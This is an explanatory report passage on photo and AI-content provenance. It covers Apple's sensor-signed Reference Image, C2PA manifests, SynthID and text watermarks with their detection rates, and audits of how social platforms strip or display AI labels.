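An ordinary trusted timestamp shows only the latest time at which a picture could have been made. Reference Image adds an earliest time. The phone regularly fetches a signed token from Apple's timestamp service, every 15 minutes on average worldwide, and keeps the most recent one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels. It can't have done so before the token existed, so the token's time is a lower bound. After the capture, the phone requests another token, which gives the upper bound. If the service issued the tokens at t₁ and t₂, the time of capture t must satisfy:

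t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂

Suppose the mechanic's phone fetches a token at 14:02, the mechanic takes the photograph at 14:09, and the phone fetches a second token at 14:10. The reference image then shows that the capture took place within those eight minutes.

Now suppose the phone loses its connection just after 14:02, the mechanic takes the photograph at 15:30, and the phone reconnects at 19:45. The window grows to 5 hours and 43 minutes. It is less precise but still correct, whereas a phone relying on its own clock could give an exact but wrong time. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *«Apple Reference Image»* that if Apple can't verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the lower bound, because the feature did not exist before then.

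An upper bound on the capture time matters when someone claims to have known something in advance, as with Buchanan's lottery ticket. Exposing an old flood photograph passed off as yesterday's takes a lower bound, which an ordinary timestamp doesn't provide. Both bounds date the capture rather than the scene, so if somebody photographed the old flood picture on a screen yesterday, the bounds would correctly give yesterday's date.

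### Development on Apple's servers

The mechanic can leave the negative on the phone indefinitely. Tapping a badge on the photograph sends it to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built to process data for its AI features without being able to read it. According to Rechsteiner, the servers then:

1. check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone,
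2. use a neural network to score whether the data has the physical characteristics of real sensor data,
3. demosaic the picture, adjust its tones and compress it into a JPEG.

Apple's signing service then signs the result with two methods, one of which is the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. Apple believed it was the only company to protect provenance records this way. C2PA added ML-DSA to its specification a few weeks later.

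Outside experts can examine the software that develops the negative but not the model that produces the score, because Apple keeps the model's workings private. Gregory considers this defensible, since publishing the model would help people defeat it. But the secrecy leaves outsiders with no way to judge how often the model wrongly rejects a genuine photograph.

Moving the work to a server also means that the server's security matters as much as the phone's. In July 2026, before Reference Image launched, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned the outside researcher who found it a $150,000 award. The finding shows that researchers can find serious faults in these servers and that Apple has reason to pay them to look, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have forged a reference image.

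### One signature for every photographer

All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell from the signature whether two of them came from the same phone. Apple presents this as protection for photographers in conflict zones, who should not have to give up their anonymity to prove a picture is genuine. Schneier (2026) writes in a brief notice, *Apple's Verified Photography System*, that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but according to Apple's description, outsiders can't do this.

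Apple exaggerates the contrast with its competitors. In the passage Schneier quotes, it says other industry solutions require a photographer or institution to vouch for an image with their own credentials. Google's Pixel 10 doesn't require this, and it uses a new key for every picture to prevent the same kind of linking. Apple also says earlier systems took the time from the general operating system, but the Pixel 10 keeps a separate, protected clock.

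The photographer is anonymous to the public but not entirely to Apple, whose revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph. Apple says the service never has access to the pictures themselves. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objection that the promised anonymity therefore depends on Apple's cloud.

Apple needs that record in order to withdraw its signature from pictures that turn out to be false. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's admission that "no security system is perfect". Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor. With such a system, Nikon might have withdrawn its signature from the pug picture without affecting genuine news photographs, provided it could tell which pictures were false. The final check uses a list stored on the viewer's device, so nobody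 else learns which photograph the viewer is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to offer this kind of private check.

Revoking a whole sensor would still discredit its genuine pictures along with the false ones. A reader of Schneier's notice worried that someone could compromise a journalist's phone to discredit all the evidence on it. Apple could limit the damage by revoking only the false pictures, but it might not be able to identify them, since a good forgery would have passed Apple's checks.

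### Protecting the route instead

In *Signing Right Away*, an academic proposal from October 2025, Jang points out that the link between the sensor and the main processor usually carries pixels without encryption or any check on where they came from. A false picture fed into that link would therefore get a valid signature.

In Jang's design, the sensor and the processor first authenticate each other. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds a short code calculated from the frame and a secret key, so the processor can detect any change. Sequence numbers prevent anyone from replaying an old frame. The data goes to a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the operating system. Software there decrypts the frame, turns it into a JPEG, and signs a C2PA manifest for it.

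Apple lets the operating system carry the pixels because they are already signed, while Jang keeps them away from the operating system until the finished picture is signed. Jang's version would need no company server to develop the picture, and any C2PA validator could read the result. But all the processing software would have to run inside the protected area, on a device that the forger may own, and a bug in it could again result in a valid signature on a false picture.

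Only Apple's design is in a product. Jang's prototype combined a small Sony camera module, a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The programmable chip needed about ten million clock cycles to calculate the code for one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels. Video at 30 frames a second would therefore require:

10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second

The chip could not do this in practice, so Jang concluded that the design needs dedicated encryption hardware. The prototype also lacked protected key storage, which was deferred to a later stage. The evidence in the manifest would still consist of statements generated by the device and backed by its manufacturer's certificate, so Jang goes too far in saying that a third party would not need to trust the device's software.

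Young and colleagues make the general case for such hardware in their report for Microsoft. They argue that high-confidence results aren't feasible when a conventional offline device, such as a camera, adds the provenance record. They consider secure enclaves, isolated areas like the one Jang uses, essential in a device if the media it captures is to be trustworthy. They also want validators to discourage people from relying too heavily on records signed by a poorly protected device.

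The argument is right about ordinary cameras, but it leaves open what has to be inside the enclave. An enclave that protects only the key would not have stopped Buchanan's Android forgery. The pixels need protection from the sensor onward, either with a signature, as in Apple's design, or with an encrypted link, as in Jang's.

### What early signing fixes

The table below compares Apple's design with the known ways of getting a valid signature on a misleading picture, assuming the design works as Apple describes.

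| Weakness | Example | With Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts the camera's key | Canon and Nikon, 2010–2011 | Much harder, since the sensor never releases its key and Apple holds the final signing key |
| Firmware sends the wrong picture for signing | Nikon Z6III, 2025 | Removed, since the sensor signs its own pixels |
| An attacker controls the operating system | Android, 2026 | Removed for the pixels, since the signature comes first |
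| The device's clock is wrong | Any camera whose clock the owner can set | Removed, since the two tokens replace the clock |
| Someone photographs a screen | A monitor showing another car's brake pad | Remains |
| Someone stages the scene or adds a false caption | A worn brake pad from somebody else's car | Remains |

Signing inside the sensor is a substantial improvement because it addresses the flaws behind the forgeries of 2025 and 2026. It also makes retouching easier to detect, since anyone who has both the edited photograph and the reference image can compare them and see what the photographer removed.

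Photographing a screen is now the obvious way around the system. Apple's confidence score may not help, because a photograph of a screen is real sensor data. Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for such pictures, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time. Sony's cameras measure depth partly to detect them.

We can estimate how much this matters with the odds ratio used earlier for the insurer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all genuine pictures arrive signed and that, of every 1,000 people with a fake, one could take over a phone's operating system and ten others could get a photograph of a screen accepted. A valid signature then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 1,000/11, or about 91. Blocking the attack on the operating system raises this only to 1,000/10, or 100. The benefit would be much larger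 if photographs of screens were easy to catch, for instance by a picture editor who checked every important picture closely for reflections and screen patterns.

The feature also cannot determine whether someone staged the scene or presented the photograph misleadingly, as iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) points out. Apple defines its central requirement, "semantic authenticity", as faithfully showing what the sensor captured, although the term could suggest a broader guarantee.

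### Apple at every stage

Gregory calls the feature serious engineering and its capture method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He also praises Apple for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity, for not relying on location data, and for preparing to revoke false images. He has campaigned for such a camera mode for more than a decade with the human-rights organisation WITNESS, so he was likely to welcome it. But he has also worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its assessment of possible harms, so he is unlikely to be biased towards a rival system.

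Schneier bases his judgement on Apple's paper and a briefing from Apple before the launch, and he reports no test of the phone. The developers' objections also concern the design. None of this shows that the sensor and the servers behave as Apple says.

For now, few people can use the feature. It works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and viewing a reference image requires a device running one of Apple's latest operating systems. Apple has promised that other companies' software will be able to display the images. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), the feature was not available in China at launch, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them.

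Apple designs the sensor, certifies its key, runs the timestamp service, develops the picture, signs it and decides whether to revoke it. An attacker has fewer places to interfere than with a conventional camera, but a customer who distrusts Apple has no one else to vouch for the picture. With C2PA, at least the certificate and the timestamp can come from other organisations.

The negative is the best material for an independent check, because it contains the sensor's own signature and the pixels from before Apple's servers processed them. Gregory compares it to film, where people could go back to the negative if they doubted a print. But once the servers have developed a picture, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the photographer recovers it. Handing over the negative is also a privacy risk. A reader of Schneier's notice quoted Apple's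 warning that an undeveloped photograph may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame, including anything the photographer zoomed in to exclude.

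## How do AI generators declare that they made something?

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can protect its signing key more easily than a camera maker can, but keeping the label on the file is harder than protecting the key.

If a garage asked ChatGPT for a picture of a worn brake pad instead of photographing one, the file would come with a signed manifest and an invisible watermark. Some generators also add a visible mark, and the company that runs the generator may keep its own records.

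### What OpenAI adds to a file

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024, starting with those from DALL·E 3, and later added them to videos from Sora. The manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an action recording that a model generated the content. It can also give the model and the time. OpenAI's generator has passed C2PA's Conformance Program, so a validator that uses the official trust list will show the signer as trusted.

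In May 2026, OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for files that have lost their manifest. OpenAI extended it to audio on 31 July.

Sora videos have also carried a visible watermark that people can read without software, but OpenAI's checking service looks only for the manifest and SynthID.

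Outsiders mostly cannot see the company's records, such as the account and the prompt. OpenAI tells users of its checking service not to infer either one from a result, so the garage's customer could learn that ChatGPT made the image of the brake pad but not who asked for it.

### One watermark, several companies

Google introduced SynthID in 2023. It had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content by the time it added image checks to its Gemini chatbot, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Nvidia became the first partner in 2025 and marked videos from its Cosmos model. Google (2026) announced three more partners at its 2026 developer conference: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. In October, Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's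 models will follow "soon".

Google and OpenAI both use the watermark alongside Content Credentials. Google Search and Chrome check for the watermark and the credentials. The credentials can also show whether a picture came from a camera and whether someone edited it with generative tools.

Detectors for the same watermark can give different answers. OpenAI's tool looks only for OpenAI's own SynthID marks, so it would find nothing in a Gemini image of a brake pad. Google's SynthID Detector checks for marks from Google and its partners. Google opened it to testers in 2025 and to everyone in October 2026, when Kohli (2026) announced the standalone version in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google's tool is therefore the best choice for a customer who wants to check for several companies' marks, but the customer has to trust Google's result.

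### Signed, but not on the trust list

Many more generators sign their output than you would guess from C2PA's official list. In early December 2026, at least 29 generation services attached Content Credentials, but only four used certificates that lead back to that list.

| Basis of the certificate | Services |
|---|---|
| C2PA's official trust list | OpenAI, Google Gemini, Stability AI, HeyGen |
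| C2PA's interim list, frozen at the end of 2025 | Adobe Firefly, Microsoft Designer, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Titan, Bria |
| Neither | Claude, Grok Imagine, Meta's Muse, Mistral Vibe, ElevenLabs, Runway, Suno, Ideogram, Kling, Flux and ten others |

Adobe and Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, still relied on the interim list. Runway had passed the Conformance Program but did not use a certificate from either list.

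An unrecognised signer is less alarming on an AI label than on a camera's, because few people gain from falsely claiming that Suno made their song. But software that acts only on trusted signatures would ignore the label on a Grok picture. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, says any C2PA-aware tool can read its credentials. Such a tool can read the contents, but a validator with only the official list would still report the signer as unknown.

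Thirteen of the 29 services began signing in or after August 2026, the month the EU's duty to mark AI output took effect. The timing suggests that the law did more to spread signing than several years of voluntary promises had. The count covers only services that sign, so it can't show what share of all generators do.

### What a company's checker can answer

A customer who suspects that a photo of a brake pad is AI-generated can upload it to OpenAI's public tool, which now accepts images, audio and PDFs. The tool reports on the credential and the watermark separately. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Content provenance*, it counts a credential as detected only if the credential passes validation, names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation action. A picture with a valid credential from another company therefore comes back as "not detected".

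| Credential | Watermark | What the customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | OpenAI's tools produced or processed this file |
| Missing | Found | The content probably came from OpenAI, but the file has lost its record and may have changed since |
| Found | Missing | OpenAI's signed statement still counts; images from before May 2026 would normally look like this |
| Missing | Missing | No conclusion about whether AI made the picture |

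People will be most tempted to misread the last row. The picture could come from another company's model, from an older OpenAI model, or from ChatGPT by way of a screenshot that weakened the watermark. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 40% of the fake brake pads in circulation still carry a mark that the tool can find, and that no real photograph does. The absence of a mark then changes the odds as follows:

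odds of AI after = odds before × Pr(no mark | AI) / Pr(no mark | photograph) = odds before × 0.6 / 1

A customer who began at even odds and found no mark would still put the chance of a fake at 37.5%. Under these assumptions, finding a mark would prove the item fake.

Even a positive result doesn't prove that AI made the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that people also use Claude to convert existing files, and that the output can carry a mark even though the content came from elsewhere. If the receptionist had asked Claude to convert the mechanic's genuine photograph to another format, the credential could correctly record that Claude had processed it, and a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that AI had generated the image of the brake pad.

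OpenAI's wording varies on what a detected signal shows. Its public tool refers to content "processed by" its products, and its documentation tells developers to treat a detected signal as evidence rather than a full history. Its help page for ordinary users goes further and says that OpenAI's tools generated the image if either signal is present. The page adds, "Errors can happen, but they are rare", but gives no figure.

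Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the page that introduces its watermark detector to the public, gives no error rate. Nemecek and colleagues' test of a different watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, produced no misses and no false alarms. But only 500 of the images in that test were unmarked, so a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6% could have gone unnoticed. At 0.6%, a tool that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag 6,000 of them as AI-generated.

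### Three answers about one photograph

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Homeland Security Secretary had already posted a picture of the same scene in which she looked composed. Reporters at The Intercept followed Google's instructions and asked Gemini whether the White House picture contained a SynthID mark. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified it, and the reporters published the finding.

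The Intercept asked again after Google said it could not reproduce the first result. The second answer didn't mention SynthID and called the picture an authentic photograph. The third said that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had not made it. *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that Google never explained why the answers differed.

Nobody disputed that someone had altered the picture, and the White House itself called it a meme. It was unclear whether Google's AI had done it, and Google owned the generator, the watermark and the only practical means of checking. Without a second detector, the reporters couldn't tell whether the first check had falsely detected a watermark or the third had missed a real one.

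Putting a chatbot in front of the detector probably caused part of the trouble. Google says Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to compose a reply. The second answer may not have involved a watermark check. In July, the fact-checker Maarten Schenk found a related fault, described in *Warning* (Schenk, 2026). Gemini appeared to mix up results for different files in the same chat, with false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.

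A standalone detector lets people check an image without a chatbot, but they still dispute the results. Two weeks after Google launched its tool worldwide, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that it had classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. The denials alone don't prove that the tool was wrong about all five, since politicians have reasons to deny using AI and may not know what an editing app did to a picture. But Google then updated the tool, which suggests that at least some of the complaints were justified.

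The method has also worked as intended. Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID mark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The mark was still there to find because whoever made the picture either didn't know about it or failed to remove it.

Young and colleagues warn that opening a detector to everyone allows "oracle attacks", in which someone uses the detector's results to learn how to defeat the watermark. They recommend extra safeguards before any public release. OpenAI limits how often developers can query its service, partly for this reason. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, notes that internet users have already made tools that they claim can remove SynthID.

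### How text carries a mark

Text is harder to label than an image because people copy the words without the file. A PDF or Office document can contain signed metadata, but the metadata is lost when someone pastes the text into an email. C2PA can also encode the metadata in the text itself as invisible characters. These can travel with a complete copy, but the check fails on an excerpt.

AI companies have turned to watermarks in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, giving each candidate a probability and then drawing one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's watermark replaces the source of this randomness, without adding hidden characters to the text. A secret key and the preceding few words determine each draw, so anyone with the key can later test whether the words fit it.

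Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's textGrain method, gave a simple example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview for a Chinese science newspaper. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". With half of the possible keys, the chance of "warm" rises to 70%, and with the other half it falls to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still comes up half the time. With any one key, however, the text favours certain words, and a detector that has the key can count them.

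With n such choices, unmarked text would contain the favoured word about 0.5n times, give or take a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Marked text would contain it about 0.7n times. The gap, measured in standard deviations, is

z = (0.7n − 0.5n) / (0.5√n) = 0.4√n

Twenty-five choices give a gap of 2, which occurs fairly often by chance, while a hundred give a gap of 4, which almost never does. Short passages are therefore hard to classify. So are passages in which the model had few suitable words to choose from, such as Anthropic's examples "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" and "2 + 2 =", where only one continuation is right. Computer code is hard to classify for the same reason.

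If the key influenced word choice more strongly, detection would be easier but the model's answers would be more alike. Li's team measures this effect as lost entropy, the amount of randomness left in a choice. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88. If the key settled the choice completely, no entropy would remain, and the model would pick the same word every time it had the same key and context. textGrain sets a limit on how much entropy can be lost.

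Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, with its own key. It has been adding the watermark to Claude's output worldwide because it has no durable way to confine the mark to the EU. This includes output from many models launched before August 2026. OpenAI switched its text watermark on by default only in the EU, and only for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through the programming interface can choose whether to use the watermark.

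### How often text detectors are right

OpenAI published detection rates for textGrain in October 2026. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, it caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones. The detection rate was noticeably lower for mathematical text.

Editing reduced detection more. Replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection falls faster than the share of original words, probably because each word choice depends on the words before it, so one substitution also affects its neighbours.

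Even at the 1% setting, the detector can wrongly flag many answers when it checks a large amount of text. Suppose a university checks 1,000 answers of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), and ChatGPT wrote 50 of them. The detector would catch 40 of those and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 950, so about one in five flagged students would be innocent.

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December by the French AI company Mistral, reports 91–95% detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the university would expect about one false accusation. The two companies ran different tests, so the figures don't show which watermark is better.

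OpenAI and Mistral each evaluated their own product, and outsiders have had little chance to repeat the work. OpenAI limits its text detector to researchers and institutions it has vetted. Anthropic offers its own in a private preview to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and some businesses. A study for the European Commission (2026) called the existing techniques promising. Its criteria included how hard a mark is to forge and whether one detector could work across companies. Each company now has its own key, so an editor who suspects AI use would have to ask each one.

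### Light help and full generation

Many people use these models to improve text they wrote themselves. Mike Masnick objected on the website Techdirt in August 2026 that a binary label such as "some AI was used on this" lumps abuse together with legitimate help for people who write in a second language and some disabled people. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same problem for press officers who have Claude tidy or translate a human-drafted release.

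Anthropic's watermark exists only in words that Claude chose, so a text that Claude proofread and corrected in a few places may not register at all. But a translation carries the full mark, because Claude chose every word. If a mechanic wrote an account of a repair in Portuguese and had Claude translate it into English, a detector would give the same result as for an account Claude had made up. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

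The test can also fail in the opposite direction. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out that someone could add nothing to a generated text but a few synonyms and still pass. Anthropic thinks light editing probably won't remove the mark completely. In OpenAI's figures for a different watermark, most texts were still caught when a tenth of the words had been changed, but most were missed when a quarter had been.

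The objection is therefore strongest for translation and heavy editing, and weak for proofreading. A manifest could in principle describe the kind of help, as it already does for a retouched photograph, but text loses its manifest as it is passed along. The watermark that remains gives only a probability that Claude chose some of the words. Li himself says that a watermark is a lead for checking where a text came from and can't show how much of it a person wrote, so a positive result can't prove to a teacher or an employer that someone cheated.

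### Generators that add nothing

All of these marks depend on someone choosing to add them. Software adds a text watermark as it chooses each word, after the model has been trained. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model controls how it chooses words. Google has published the code for its text watermark so that other developers can use it, but a person who wants unmarked text can leave it out.

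Developer settings can affect marking even on a company's own servers. Anthropic warns that some older Claude models may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes how the model samples words.

Stability AI signs images from its own online services with a certificate from C2PA's official list. But its Stable Diffusion XL model, which Nemecek and colleagues used for their test images, is also free to download, so someone forging a photograph can run it without adding any mark.

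## What happens to the labels after a file is uploaded?

Suppose the garage asks ChatGPT for a picture of a worn brake pad and posts it on Instagram. The file from OpenAI has a signed manifest and an invisible watermark, but social media platforms make their own copies of uploads, so the customer's phone receives a different file.

A platform typically shrinks a picture to fit a phone screen, compresses it again to save bandwidth, and may convert it to another format. It turns a video into several versions for fast and slow connections. Each time, software decodes the content and writes a new file, and it copies the metadata only if programmed to. Removing metadata is often sensible, since a phone photograph may contain the coordinates of somebody's home.

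Copying the manifest into the new file would not be enough, because the hard binding would no longer match. To keep the history intact, the platform would have to check the incoming manifest and then sign a new one that lists the original as an ingredient, as the receptionist's editing program did. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform uploaded media.

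Taking a screenshot also loses the manifest, because the phone creates a new image from what is on the screen. A platform that receives the screenshot can't preserve the manifest because it was never uploaded.

A platform that doesn't keep the manifest can still read it during the upload and display its own label. The customer then learns that AI made the picture but can't verify the signature, and the label is lost when somebody saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. Tests of platforms therefore have to check both whether viewers see a label and whether the signed manifest survives.

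### One video on eight platforms

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that its Content Credential included the words "Created using Generative AI". They posted the video on eight major platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential, according to *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The disclosure said "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

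One clip per platform is too small a sample to measure how often labels appear. But the credential was lost on all eight platforms, which can hardly be an accident.

### Hundreds of posts

The news site Indicator ran a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of AI images. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

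Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The same company ran both the generator and the platform, so poor cooperation between companies can't explain these failures.

Indicator repeated the audit in 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a label appeared depended on how the tool had made the file, which device was used to upload it and which platform received it. Some of the problems came from the generators. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to the output of its own AI website.

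### Ten generators, four platforms

The most detailed test took place on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's duty to mark AI output took effect. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they had 17 files. They posted these from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube.

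The following table compares their results with Indicator's second audit.

| Platform | Indicator, 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Together, the four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Rijsbosch and colleagues give this as the rate for content with standard AI signals, but the two files from the tool Luma had only a visible watermark. Excluding uploads of those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, or 65%.

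Instagram seems to have improved a great deal. It labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose output it had mostly failed to label in Indicator's audit. But five files is a small sample, and the two tests used different accounts and prompts.

The remaining failures are hard to explain. TikTok and YouTube both say they read Content Credentials, yet neither labelled OpenAI's signed video. X labelled signed files from OpenAI and Google but not from Adobe. This may be because some platforms look for marks from particular companies instead of running a full validator. YouTube did label the Luma video, which had no machine-readable mark, so YouTube's own detection software probably recognised it.

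The researchers also downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except for those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, where a C2PA validator could find it. TikTok had promised something similar when it adopted the standard, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*. Its label is separate from the generator's signed statement, which was usually lost.

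These test files went straight from the generator to the platform. Everyday posts have often passed through other apps first, and platforms labelled them at a lower rate. The researchers searched the four platforms for words such as "war" and "police" and examined 400 of the posts they found by hand. They identified 43 as deepfakes, realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Fourteen of these (33%) had a platform label.

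The deepfakes in the wider sample of 500 posts, which also included posts found by searching for AI terms, had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers probably missed some, because they counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs. Five posts they had judged unclear or apparently genuine had a platform's AI label.

### What viewers see

Platforms that read a credential usually reduce it to a few words. Instagram shows "AI info", and X shows "Made with AI" with nothing to click for more detail. TikTok distinguishes between labels from the creator and labels from the platform. YouTube sometimes names the source of the signal, for example "Info from OpenAI". LinkedIn shows more of the credential, with a "Cr" icon that opens some of the details.

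Some labels are easy to miss because viewers have to open the description to see them. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' full set of 10,722 posts, viewers could see 82% of YouTube's AI labels and 60% of Instagram's without doing so. TikTok and X displayed all of theirs directly.

In May 2026, YouTube made its AI labels more prominent and introduced automatic detection. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says that creators can correct a label if the company's software has made a mistake, but can't remove it if C2PA metadata marks the whole video as AI-generated. The restriction is reasonable in most cases, because a signed statement is better evidence than a detector's guess. But it could hurt the victim of a reversal attack, in which someone posts the victim's genuine recording with a false AI credential.

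A platform can also read the metadata correctly and still apply a misleading label. Meta began using the label "Made with AI" in May 2024 and soon found that it was flagging content with minor AI edits, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported that some Photoshop tools triggered the label even if AI had left 99% of the picture untouched. Meta changed the wording that July. In September it announced another change for real photographs with AI edits, which PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) described as less penalising to photographers.

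Platforms also ask creators to label their own posts. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending creators who fail to label realistic AI images and videos. It admitted that its systems "may not always get this right" and said creators could request a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). If Instagram's software misclassifies a genuine photograph as AI-generated, the photographer could lose viewers until someone corrects the mistake.

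### Companies on both sides

Google, Meta and Microsoft all sat on C2PA's steering committee when The Washington Post ran its test. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. So companies that helped steer the standard also ran platforms that discarded its records.

TikTok joined the committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) praised TikTok's "early and scaled implementation" and said the platform had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total includes labels added by creators and labels based on watermarks, so it doesn't show how often TikTok acts on a credential. Two months later, TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's signed files in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test.

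The companies have said little about why they remove credentials. Google told The Washington Post that adoption "will take time". Meta, TikTok and X did not reply to the newspaper, and LinkedIn declined to comment on the record. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave Indicator information on background, did not dispute its findings, and described labelling as a work in progress.

Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped to drive C2PA, gave Indicator a partial explanation. He said that many platforms read the data, but some use it internally without showing it to users. TikTok says in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that labels can disappear when people re-upload or edit content elsewhere. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a platform would drop a credential that arrived intact.

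Brendan Quinn of the International Press Telecommunications Council told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. Signing new copies of billions of files may take more work than he suggests, but TikTok already writes C2PA data into downloads, so it must be possible. Platforms may also have a commercial reason for holding back. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI, and note that this could discourage disclosure.

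### Finding the lost record

A soft binding could make some of these lost labels recoverable. If Instagram discards the attached manifest, a validator can use the picture's watermark to retrieve a stored copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues that watermarks and manifests are most useful together when the watermark leads to the manifest instead of repeating its claim.

In their Microsoft report, Young and colleagues recommend combining a signature with a watermark because the signature guards against forgery and the watermark survives uploading. But they do not rate even this combination as able to resist a deliberate attempt to remove both.

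The combination helps less with ordinary uploads than it first appears to. Only four of Young and colleagues' 20 high-confidence results depend on the watermark, and all four also require the hash in the stored manifest to match the file. The hash still matches if software has deleted the manifest without changing the picture data. But if Instagram has recompressed the picture, it no longer matches, and the public would see no result.

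This caution makes sense for a news photograph, which someone may have edited since the signing, but it seems too strict for an AI label. A generated picture of a brake pad is still generated after compression, and a customer would probably want to know that its watermark led to a record from OpenAI. A validator could report this as a probable match and show the stored thumbnail for comparison. The main risk is that a forged watermark could lead the customer to a record for a different picture. The thumbnail would help expose the mismatch.

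Young and colleagues also say that researchers still need to work out whether to connect companies' separate manifest stores through a central system or a decentralised one. Meanwhile, companies are building recovery systems for their own use. In November 2025, TikTok said it would add an invisible watermark to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. The watermark can help TikTok recognise a video that someone edits and reposts there, but only TikTok can read it, so it doesn't help viewers on other platforms.

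### Why platforms can't rely on fingerprints

Young and colleagues rule out fingerprints as a route to high-confidence results, even though with a fingerprint there is nothing in the file to remove. Companies already use fingerprints to find copies of copyrighted videos and known images of child sexual abuse.

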